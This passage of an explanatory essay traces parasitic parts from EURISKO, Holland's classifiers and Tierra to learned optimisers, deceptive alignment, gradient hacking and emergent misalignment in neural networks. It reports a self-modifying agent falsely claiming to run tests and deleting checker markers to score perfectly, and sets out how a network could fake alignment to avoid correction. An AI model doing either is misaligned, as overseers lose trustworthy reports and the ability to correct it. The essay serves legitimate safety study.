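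These doubts matter less for H59. Lenat had little reason to invent an embarrassing fault in his own program, and the log shows that the trick would have been easy. But he doesn't say how long H59 went unnoticed or whether it cost EURISKO any discoveries.

### The bucket brigade

Protecting the records stops a rule from falsely adding its name to them, but a rule can still collect credit by being in the right place. John Holland of the University of Michigan tried to solve the wider problem of assigning credit with a payment scheme. His "classifier systems" consist of simple rules that respond to messages and post new ones. Each rule has a strength, which works like a bank balance. To act, a rule pays part of its strength to the rule whose message it answered. When the system succeeds, the reward goes to the rules active at that moment. Holland called this the bucket brigade, after the line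 of people who pass water to a fire, although the payments move backwards along the line.

A hypothetical robot has three rules. The first picks up a key, the second unlocks a door, and the third goes through it to a reward of 100. Each rule gives 10% of its strength to the one before it, and all three start at zero. After the first run, the third rule has 100 and the others have nothing. On the second run it gives 10 to the second rule, which gives 1 to the first rule on the third run. Eventually all three settle at a strength of 1,000, where each receives 100 per run and gives away 100. The rule that picks up the key ends up with as much credit as the rule that reaches the reward, although it acts two steps earlier.

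Suppose we add a relay, a rule that only passes the second rule's message on to the third. The relay starts with a strength of 200, the third rule now responds to the relay, and no other rule competes for the relay's place. On the first pass, the relay receives 100 and gives only 20 to the second rule.

| Passes since the relay joined | Strength of the relay | Strength of the rule that unlocks the door |
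|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 528 | 738 |
| 10 | 721 | 690 |
| 20 | 903 | 784 |
| 50 | 996 | 977 |

By the tenth pass the useless relay is stronger than the rule that unlocks the door. The useful rule recovers later, but the relay stays, because the third rule passes back the same amount of credit whichever rule comes before it and would end up with no more if the relay were removed. Holland's systems also bred new rules from the strong ones, so a relay at full strength would have as many offspring as a useful rule. More relays could then join the chain, and the robot would take longer and longer to reach the door.

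### Hayek's two rules

Eric Baum, a researcher at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, thought Holland had the right idea but had left out some of what makes a market work. Between 1996 and 2000 he built several versions of a program named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices can coordinate people better than a central planner can. The program consists of many small agents, each a piece of code with some money. At every step the agents bid for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, makes its move, keeps any reward that results, and then sells the right to the next winner. Agents that run out of money disappear, and successful ones pay for new agents.

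The auction eventually bankrupts the relay. Suppose the third rule is willing to pay 90 for its turn. The relay can get in ahead of it only by paying more, say 91. The relay changes nothing and then sells the turn to the third rule for 90, so it loses 1 each time.

Baum insisted on two conditions. The first is that money is conserved, meaning that agents can pay each other, but new money comes only from rewards for solving the task. Suppose the program instead gave an agent 1 unit for every move. Two agents could take turns picking up a block and putting it down, paying each other 50 each time. After 1,000 moves they would have gained 1,000 between them without solving anything. If money is conserved, they only pass the same 50 back and forth, and the agent holding the turn when time runs out has paid for a turn it can't sell. H59 violated this condition, because its signature created Worth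 that no other rule had given up.

Baum's other condition is respect for property. Only the agent that has bought the right to act may act, and no other agent may take its money or its reward. Suppose an agent pays 80 to make the last useful move and the reward is 100, so it profits by 20. If four idle agents could also be active at that moment and share the reward equally with it, the useful agent would get only 20 and lose 60. Agents would crowd around the reward like the boats in Gordon's fishery, and those that had paid for their turn would go broke first. Holland's systems were open to this problem because many rules could be active at once.

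Baum and Igor Durdanovic tested Hayek on a blocks-world task, in which a program must copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving other blocks one at a time between three stacks. They reported in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem-Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000) that agents that began as random code learned to solve almost all random problems with stacks 200 blocks high. Competing methods solved problems with stacks of at most 8 blocks. Hayek also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

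The gap is impressive, but it doesn't measure how much the two conditions contributed, because the competing methods differed from Hayek in many other ways. Baum argued for the conditions partly by collecting examples from biology, real economies and earlier AI programs in which something like them was missing and disaster followed. An earlier version of Hayek also had to be given simple features to look for and extra rewards along the way to solve blocks problems of any size. Hayek's approach never became a standard way of training programs. Most later systems use gradient descent, which adjusts all of a program's numbers together instead of letting separate parts bid against each other.

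### Tierra, where nothing keeps score

EURISKO and Hayek were both supposed to solve problems, so a part that gained without helping was cheating by the designer's standard. In 1991 the biologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a simulated computer with no task. He started it with one 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. Random errors changed some of the copies, and when memory filled up, the system removed old programs and those that made many mistakes.

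Before long, programs of 45 instructions appeared that had lost their copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. These parasites can't reproduce alone, but near a host they reproduce faster because they copy only 45 instructions instead of 80. If parasites become too common, they crowd out the hosts they depend on, and their own numbers fall.

Some hosts then became resistant. Others exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran their copying code, they took over its processor and made it copy them instead. Once these programs had driven out the parasites, some came to rely on one another for copying, and even shorter cheats evolved to exploit them.

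In Tierra, Ray prevented programs from overwriting each other's code but let them read and run it. Lenat's protected code similarly prevented vandalism and forgery, but did not stop one part from living off another's work. Tierra's defence against parasites had to evolve, as gene suppressors did in fruit flies, because nobody was there to decide that the parasites were a fault.

### Language-model agents that change themselves

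Some language-model agents can now rewrite their own code, tools or memory, and at least one has tampered with its score much as H59 did. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent modify its own program. They kept an archive of versions and tended to build new ones from those that scored well. The best version solved 50% of a set of real programming problems, up from 20% at the start.

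Sometimes an agent claimed to have run a tool, such as a software test, when it hadn't. The researchers tried to breed this fault out with a checker that looked for markers in the agent's records. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions. Here a whole agent cheated instead of one rule inside it, but in both cases the thing being scored could edit the evidence. The researchers caught it because they had kept a record of every change.

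*Your Agent May Misevolve* (September 2025), by Shuai Shao and colleagues, tested more broadly whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves, which they called "misevolution". They studied changes to the model, its memory, its tools and its way of organising work. One coding agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful software before it had built up a memory of past jobs, but only 54.4% afterwards. It produced harmful code for 0.6% of requests before and 20.6% after. Its memory came from ordinary programming work, and nobody had put harmful examples into it.

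They also described a customer-service agent whose memory linked refunds with high ratings, and which began to offer refunds to customers who hadn't asked for one. The refunds had earned those ratings, so this wasn't false credit like H59's. The fault was in the measure, because the company wanted satisfied customers but not at the cost of needless refunds. Baum's two conditions would not have helped, since a market that meets them still selects for whatever is rewarded. The study is good evidence that self-improvement can make an agent less cautious. It is weaker evidence of parts competing inside an agent, because it mostly measured how the whole agent behaved and not whether some memories crowded out others.

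*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), by Zidi Xiong and colleagues, comes closer to that. When an agent finds a remembered job that resembles the current one, it tends to produce a similar answer. Saving that answer in effect copies the memory, so wrong answers can spread as well as right ones. Xiong and colleagues found that checking records before saving them, and deleting those that proved unhelpful, raised performance by about 10 percentage points on average compared with saving everything.

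## Learned optimisers inside a neural network

Lenat caught H59 because he could read EURISKO's rules one at a time. A neural network has numbers called weights instead of such rules, and a large network has billions of them. Training sets the weights automatically, so the people who build a network often don't know how it works. Some researchers worry that training could produce a network that searches for ways to reach a goal nobody chose, or a part of a network that works against the rest.

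### How gradient descent works

A network turns an input into an output mostly by multiplying by numbers called weights and adding the results. Training usually starts from random weights. In gradient descent, a program runs the network on some examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. For each weight, the program works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the whole process many thousands of times.

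Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, *w*. The input is 2, the correct output is 6, and *w* starts at 1. The network outputs 2, so the error is 4 and the loss (the error squared) is 16. The slope of the loss at this point is −16. With a step size of 0.05, *w* rises by 0.8 to 1.8, and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step takes *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and *w* keeps moving towards 3.

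In reinforcement learning, the network takes actions, and training adjusts its weights to make rewarded actions more likely, with no list of right answers. With or without such a list, training selects for good results but doesn't specify how the network should get them.

### Why training might favour search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that training might get good results by producing a network that searches for them itself. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective stored inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because a person did the searching when designing it. They call a trained network that searches in this way a "mesa-optimiser", from a Greek word for "below", because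 it sits one level below the training process.

Fixed rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly. In chess, most positions in a long game are new, and a player who can look ahead copes with them better than one who has memorised replies. Hubinger and colleagues capture this in a small model. Training has a budget *P* and must prepare the network for *N* situations, each needing a different response. It can spend *f*(*x*) on a search method that contributes *x* in every situation. The rest of the budget goes on ready-made rules, which it has to divide among the situations. The total for each situation is therefore

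*x* + (*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N*.

If *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*², the best division looks like this:

| Number of situations | Contribution of search | Contribution of ready-made rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 187.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows what resources a search method needs in a real network. The model only gives a reason to expect more search as tasks become more varied.

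Search can also be compact. A general method for solving mazes takes up less room than a list of every turn in a long maze, and training tends to favour simple solutions. But gradient descent moves in small steps, so it may never reach a search method that is useless until most of it is in place.

A network that searches needs an objective, and training checks only whether the objective gives good results on the training examples. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained with a reward for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent may competently navigate to the furniture.

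The wrong objective may even be easier to learn, because pursuing it can take less computation. A child who cared only about passing on genes would have to figure out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later before deciding to avoid it. A child who dislikes pain can make the same decision much faster.

In the most worrying version, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, the network knows what training rewards and does it to keep training from changing its own, different objective. Suppose a robot's objective is to reach corner B of a grid, while training rewards reaching corner A. The robot runs five times, and training can change it after each of the first two runs but not later. If it goes to B on the first run, training replaces its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its objective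 and can reach B on the other three. This strategy makes sense only for a network that has an objective extending beyond the next update, knows roughly what training rewards, and expects training to end. Such a network would have a reason to deceive, but this doesn't show that training is likely to produce one.

### Humans as daemons of natural selection

An older name for a learned optimiser is "optimisation daemon". LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces a similar idea to a December 2003 mailing-list message by Wei Dai. Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, a fuller account from about 2016, uses humans as its main example. Natural selection gave humans brains that could plan, and their goals at first matched reproduction fairly well. Then people began to share ideas and change their surroundings, and many now decide not to have children.

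Humans are good evidence that selection for one thing can produce a searcher that aims at something else, but they are weaker evidence about neural networks. Natural selection acts on DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly, while gradient descent adjusts each weight directly. Hubinger and colleagues think that the need to fit a brain's design into DNA may have favoured compact, general methods such as search, and ordinary training has no such constraint.

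Early humans could not have known that genes existed, so they could hardly have made copying them a goal. But a language model can read about how developers train language models, which might help it learn the intended objective or pretend to have learned it. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with evolution won't stand up to intense scrutiny, and they wanted to replace the word "daemon" because it makes the systems sound human.

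### A network that searches and a part that rebels

People often confuse three claims about learned optimisers: that a whole network is an optimiser, that one part of it is, and that one part works against the rest. A network that plays chess by looking ahead would be an optimiser as a whole. Another chess network might contain a planning part that the other parts use. Neither case involves conflict inside the network. A part is a harmful subagent in the strict sense only if it works against the rest, as the *t* haplotype does in a mouse.

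Hubinger and colleagues are writing about whole networks. They say that a mesa-optimiser is "not some emergent subagent inside that neural network". A network whose parts all work towards the wrong objective could still do more damage than one in which a single part works against the rest. But developers would have to look for something different, because the first network has no separate harmful part to find and remove.

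In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe an agent, Emmy, who might start other optimisers as subroutines while she thinks, perhaps by accident. These could cause trouble if they became powerful and had different goals from hers.

### Would a perfect reasoner have daemons?

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took up this problem in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017). Taylor imagined an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It could think about rockets, or it could simulate an alien civilisation and ask the aliens for a design. Their design might work but also serve their own purposes, for instance by carrying robots that obey them. Taylor found it odd that the agent would need to ask. The aliens exist only inside the agent's own calculations, so whatever they know about rockets should be available to the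 agent too.

Her toy example shows when it isn't. A hash function scrambles a text into a string of zeros and ones that nobody can practically reverse. Suppose a rocket design works only if its hash begins with 100 zeros, and is treacherous if the design itself begins with a 1. The aliens know two working designs, one honest and one treacherous, and they hand over the treacherous one. The agent can check that it works. Finding an honest one by trial and error would take about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, or some 40 trillion years at a billion attempts a second. The agent prefers the treacherous design to no rocket, so it accepts. If it could see what the aliens know, it would ignore their advice and choose the honest design.

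*Open question*, a post about the smallest possible circuits, relies on a similar intuition. If a daemon always concludes that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and just predict well. The post doesn't prove this, and real networks are much larger than the smallest that could do the same task.

According to LessWrong Wiki's dates, Taylor argued twelve days after her first post that this reassurance doesn't extend to agents with limited time. The quickest way to solve some problems may be to run a search the agent can't understand. An efficient agent would then accept some risk of daemons and spend part of its resources on defences, which she compared to an immune system. A daemon that took over would need its own defences against daemons, just as a cancer that somehow learned to live like a whale would have to control cancer.

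The overhead of protecting an agent from its own parts depends on how many levels need guarding. If each level uses 10% more resources to protect itself from the level below, seven levels nearly double the total, because 1.1⁷ is about 1.95. The brain's visual system never seems to attempt a takeover, which led one reader to doubt that well-built minds have this problem at all. That is a fair point about brains, but the visual system has been through a very long period of selection against that kind of failure.

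### Demons in an imperfect search

John Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* explains how an opposed part might arise without any intelligence. He pictures gradient descent as a ball rolling down a hilly landscape with many dimensions. The ball responds only to the slope beneath it, so a small bump can hide a steep drop. Some bumps happen to steer the ball along a path where those same bumps grow taller. When two bumps push in different directions, the ball follows one and leaves the other behind. Over time the ball ends up between high walls, among the bumps that steer it best, and hardly descends any more.

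Wentworth sees the same pattern in genes that raise their own odds of being inherited, and in managers who choose projects that make them look good and then change how the company evaluates projects. In each case, a second selection process develops inside the first and exploits gaps in how the first one selects.

Readers asked how a demon differs from the ordinary dead ends that every search method sometimes hits. Wentworth replied that the difference is competition between the things that steer the search. H59 may have been only a dead end by that test, since it isn't clear that a rival better at stealing credit would ever have replaced it. Another reader pointed out that a programmer can restart a search from an earlier copy, whereas a body can't get back the food that a tumour has used.

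*Tessellating Hills* describes a small version of Wentworth's landscape that a reader soon built. The ball could gain by moving steadily in one main direction, but 16 patterns of small hills could push it sideways. Each pattern grew stronger as the ball moved in that pattern's direction. The ball made good progress for about 2,500 steps. Then some of the patterns began to reinforce themselves, and by step 4,000 the ball was stuck.

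The builder accepted that the model was contrived, because the self-reinforcement was there from the start. It's also doubtful that the patterns competed. Someone else got a similar result with a single sideways direction, which suggests that the ball may have caught on the first awkward ridge. The model shows that gradient descent can get trapped by something that its own progress strengthens, but not that this happens in real networks.

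### How gradient descent treats a part that does harm

The most direct reply to these worries is Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023). A "gradient hacker" is a part of a network that steers training towards its own objective. The post describes a failed attempt to build one by hand. Gradient descent adjusts every weight at the same time, including those inside the hacker and those that carry its inputs and outputs. Each step depends only on the current gradient, so the hacker can't avoid being changed now by improving the network's performance later.

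Suppose the right answer is 10. The useful part of a network produces 10, but a saboteur adds 2 by sending a signal of 2 through a connection of strength 1. With a step size of 0.05, one round of gradient descent cuts the signal to 1.8 and the connection to 0.6, so the saboteur now adds only 1.08. The useful part's output also falls, from 10 to 9.8. Together, these changes reduce the network's error from 2 to 0.88.

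If training continues, the error disappears, but the saboteur remains at about 0.4 and the useful part settles at about 9.6 to compensate. Gradient descent removes the saboteur's effect on the score, which doesn't require removing the saboteur itself. If a part did harm only in situations that never came up in training, it wouldn't affect the training score, so training would not act to remove it.

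Conjecture contrasts gradient descent with genetic algorithms, which copy and randomly alter whole programs and keep those that score better. Genetic algorithms accept any change that helps overall, so a harmful part can survive by being copied along with a useful one. This fits the earlier cases of EURISKO, Tierra and mice, which all copied whole units and had parasites or something close to them.

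Real training also differs from the idealised version. Programmers often cap the size of each update, so a part with enormous weights might take a very long time to shrink. They average the slopes over a batch of examples, which could in theory let a part do harm on some and make up for it on others. Some networks contain components that gradient descent can't adjust. In reinforcement learning, the network's actions affect which data it sees next, so a part could influence its own training. Conjecture limits its strongest claims to training on fixed data, but developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning.

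### CoinRun and the wrong target

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin to random places after training, the agents still dodged enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents had kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal.

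An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, found that an agent that ignored the coin still got it in 55.50% of levels. The study's own agent got it in 59.13%, and the difference could come entirely from that agent being better at staying alive.

More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents improved greatly when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an independent replication, reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

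The CoinRun experiment supports the claim that good training results can leave open which goal an agent has learned. It does not prove the stronger claim that the agent contains a learned optimiser with the wrong objective, because a fixed habit of moving right would produce the same behaviour without any search. Langosco and colleagues write that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization".

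One of their tests came closer to finding conflict between parts of an agent. The agents had an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, and a coin's presence made no clear difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases, leaving the place the critic rated highest. The two parts had therefore learned different wrong targets, but they weren't working against each other, because the critic didn't influence the moves after training.

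### Planning in a network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network of 1.29 million weights that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without anyone programming it to plan.

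Researchers trained a simple formula that used the network's internal activity to predict which way each box would move. It was over 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead. To check that the network used this information, they edited the activity to point a box in a different direction, and the box followed in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried every alternative direction and counted a success if the box took any of them without getting trapped. The network also solved more levels when it had extra time at the start, and it had learned to gain time by walking in circles before a risky push.

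A plan doesn't have to come from a search. Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as producing several full or partial plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. In 2024 they found no sign that the network compared the values of different plans, although they had low confidence in this result.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the method. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid the size of the board. In 59 of them, activity on a square shows which way a box or the player will later move from there. Wiping the stored memory of those 59 channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Wiping a random 37 of the 59, to compare equal numbers of channels, still lowered it by 41.3%.

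The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps so that another route can form. Stronger paths suppress weaker ones that conflict with them. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) had already suggested that the network plans from both ends. Four other networks, trained separately, had the same kinds of channels.

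This is the best evidence here that training can produce a whole network that plans. The network probably counts as an optimiser in a loose sense, but it is less clear whether it meets the stricter definition, because nobody has found a stored objective that it uses to score its plans. The path channels are also a reasonable example of a planning part inside a larger network, but the wiping test shows that this part helps the rest. If it worked against the rest, the network should have done better without it.

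### Emergent misalignment and personas

In early 2025, researchers found that training a language model further on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code without telling the user, could make it start giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looks for the cause inside the model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Feature number 10 was the most effective at pushing the original model towards misalignment when they turned it up. In the model's original training text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It was also active on prompts designed to make a chatbot play a different character. The researchers therefore named it the "toxic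 persona" and concluded that it represents a simulated character rather than a single trait.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended this to four models with public weights. Harmful training strengthened features linked to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to get round a chatbot's rules. It weakened features linked to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Turning up individual features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate back almost to normal. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

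Hubinger and colleagues speculated in 2019 that a system trained to predict people might need something like human judgement inside it, including motives. A persona feature looks a little like that. Thinking of it as a character also helps predict what the model will do, since a villain who writes bad code can be expected to give bad medical advice too. By this report's test, that is some reason to call it a subagent.

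The evidence gives little reason to think the feature is opposed to the rest of the model. Turning the feature up changes how the whole model behaves, more like a change of role than a struggle between parts. Training on the harmful examples rewarded villainous answers, so gradient descent strengthened the feature in the ordinary way, without the feature having to resist or trick it. Neither study shows that a persona searches for plans or keeps an objective from one conversation to the next. The results show that a narrow change in training can have broad effects through a few features, which is worrying, but they don't establish any of the three claims about optimisers.

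### What would count as an opposed part

None of these studies found a part of a neural network with a lasting objective opposed to the rest, and no other published study seems to have either. This is only weak evidence that such parts don't exist. Even in the small Sokoban network, the researchers couldn't tell what 21 of the 96 channels did, and the largest language models have many thousands of times as many weights.

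To show convincingly that a network contains a learned optimiser, researchers would first need to find specific weights or channels that select between options by some criterion. Changing the criterion should change the selections predictably, as editing the Sokoban plans did. The criterion should also stay the same across tasks and through further training. Otherwise it might only be part of a role that the model adopts in response to certain prompts.

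Researchers would then need to show that the part works against the rest of the network. Removing it should make the network better at what its other parts do, while removing a random part of the same size should not. Useless or clumsy parts could also pass that test, so the most informative experiment would be to keep training the network on examples where the part does harm. An ordinary fault should shrink, as the saboteur's signal did. The part would be a harmful subagent in the strict sense if it kept its influence by altering the training updates and lost that influence when researchers blocked that route. Researchers could plant such a part to learn whether gradient descent can fail to remove it, but to show that training produces harmful subagents, they would still have to find one that nobody had planted.
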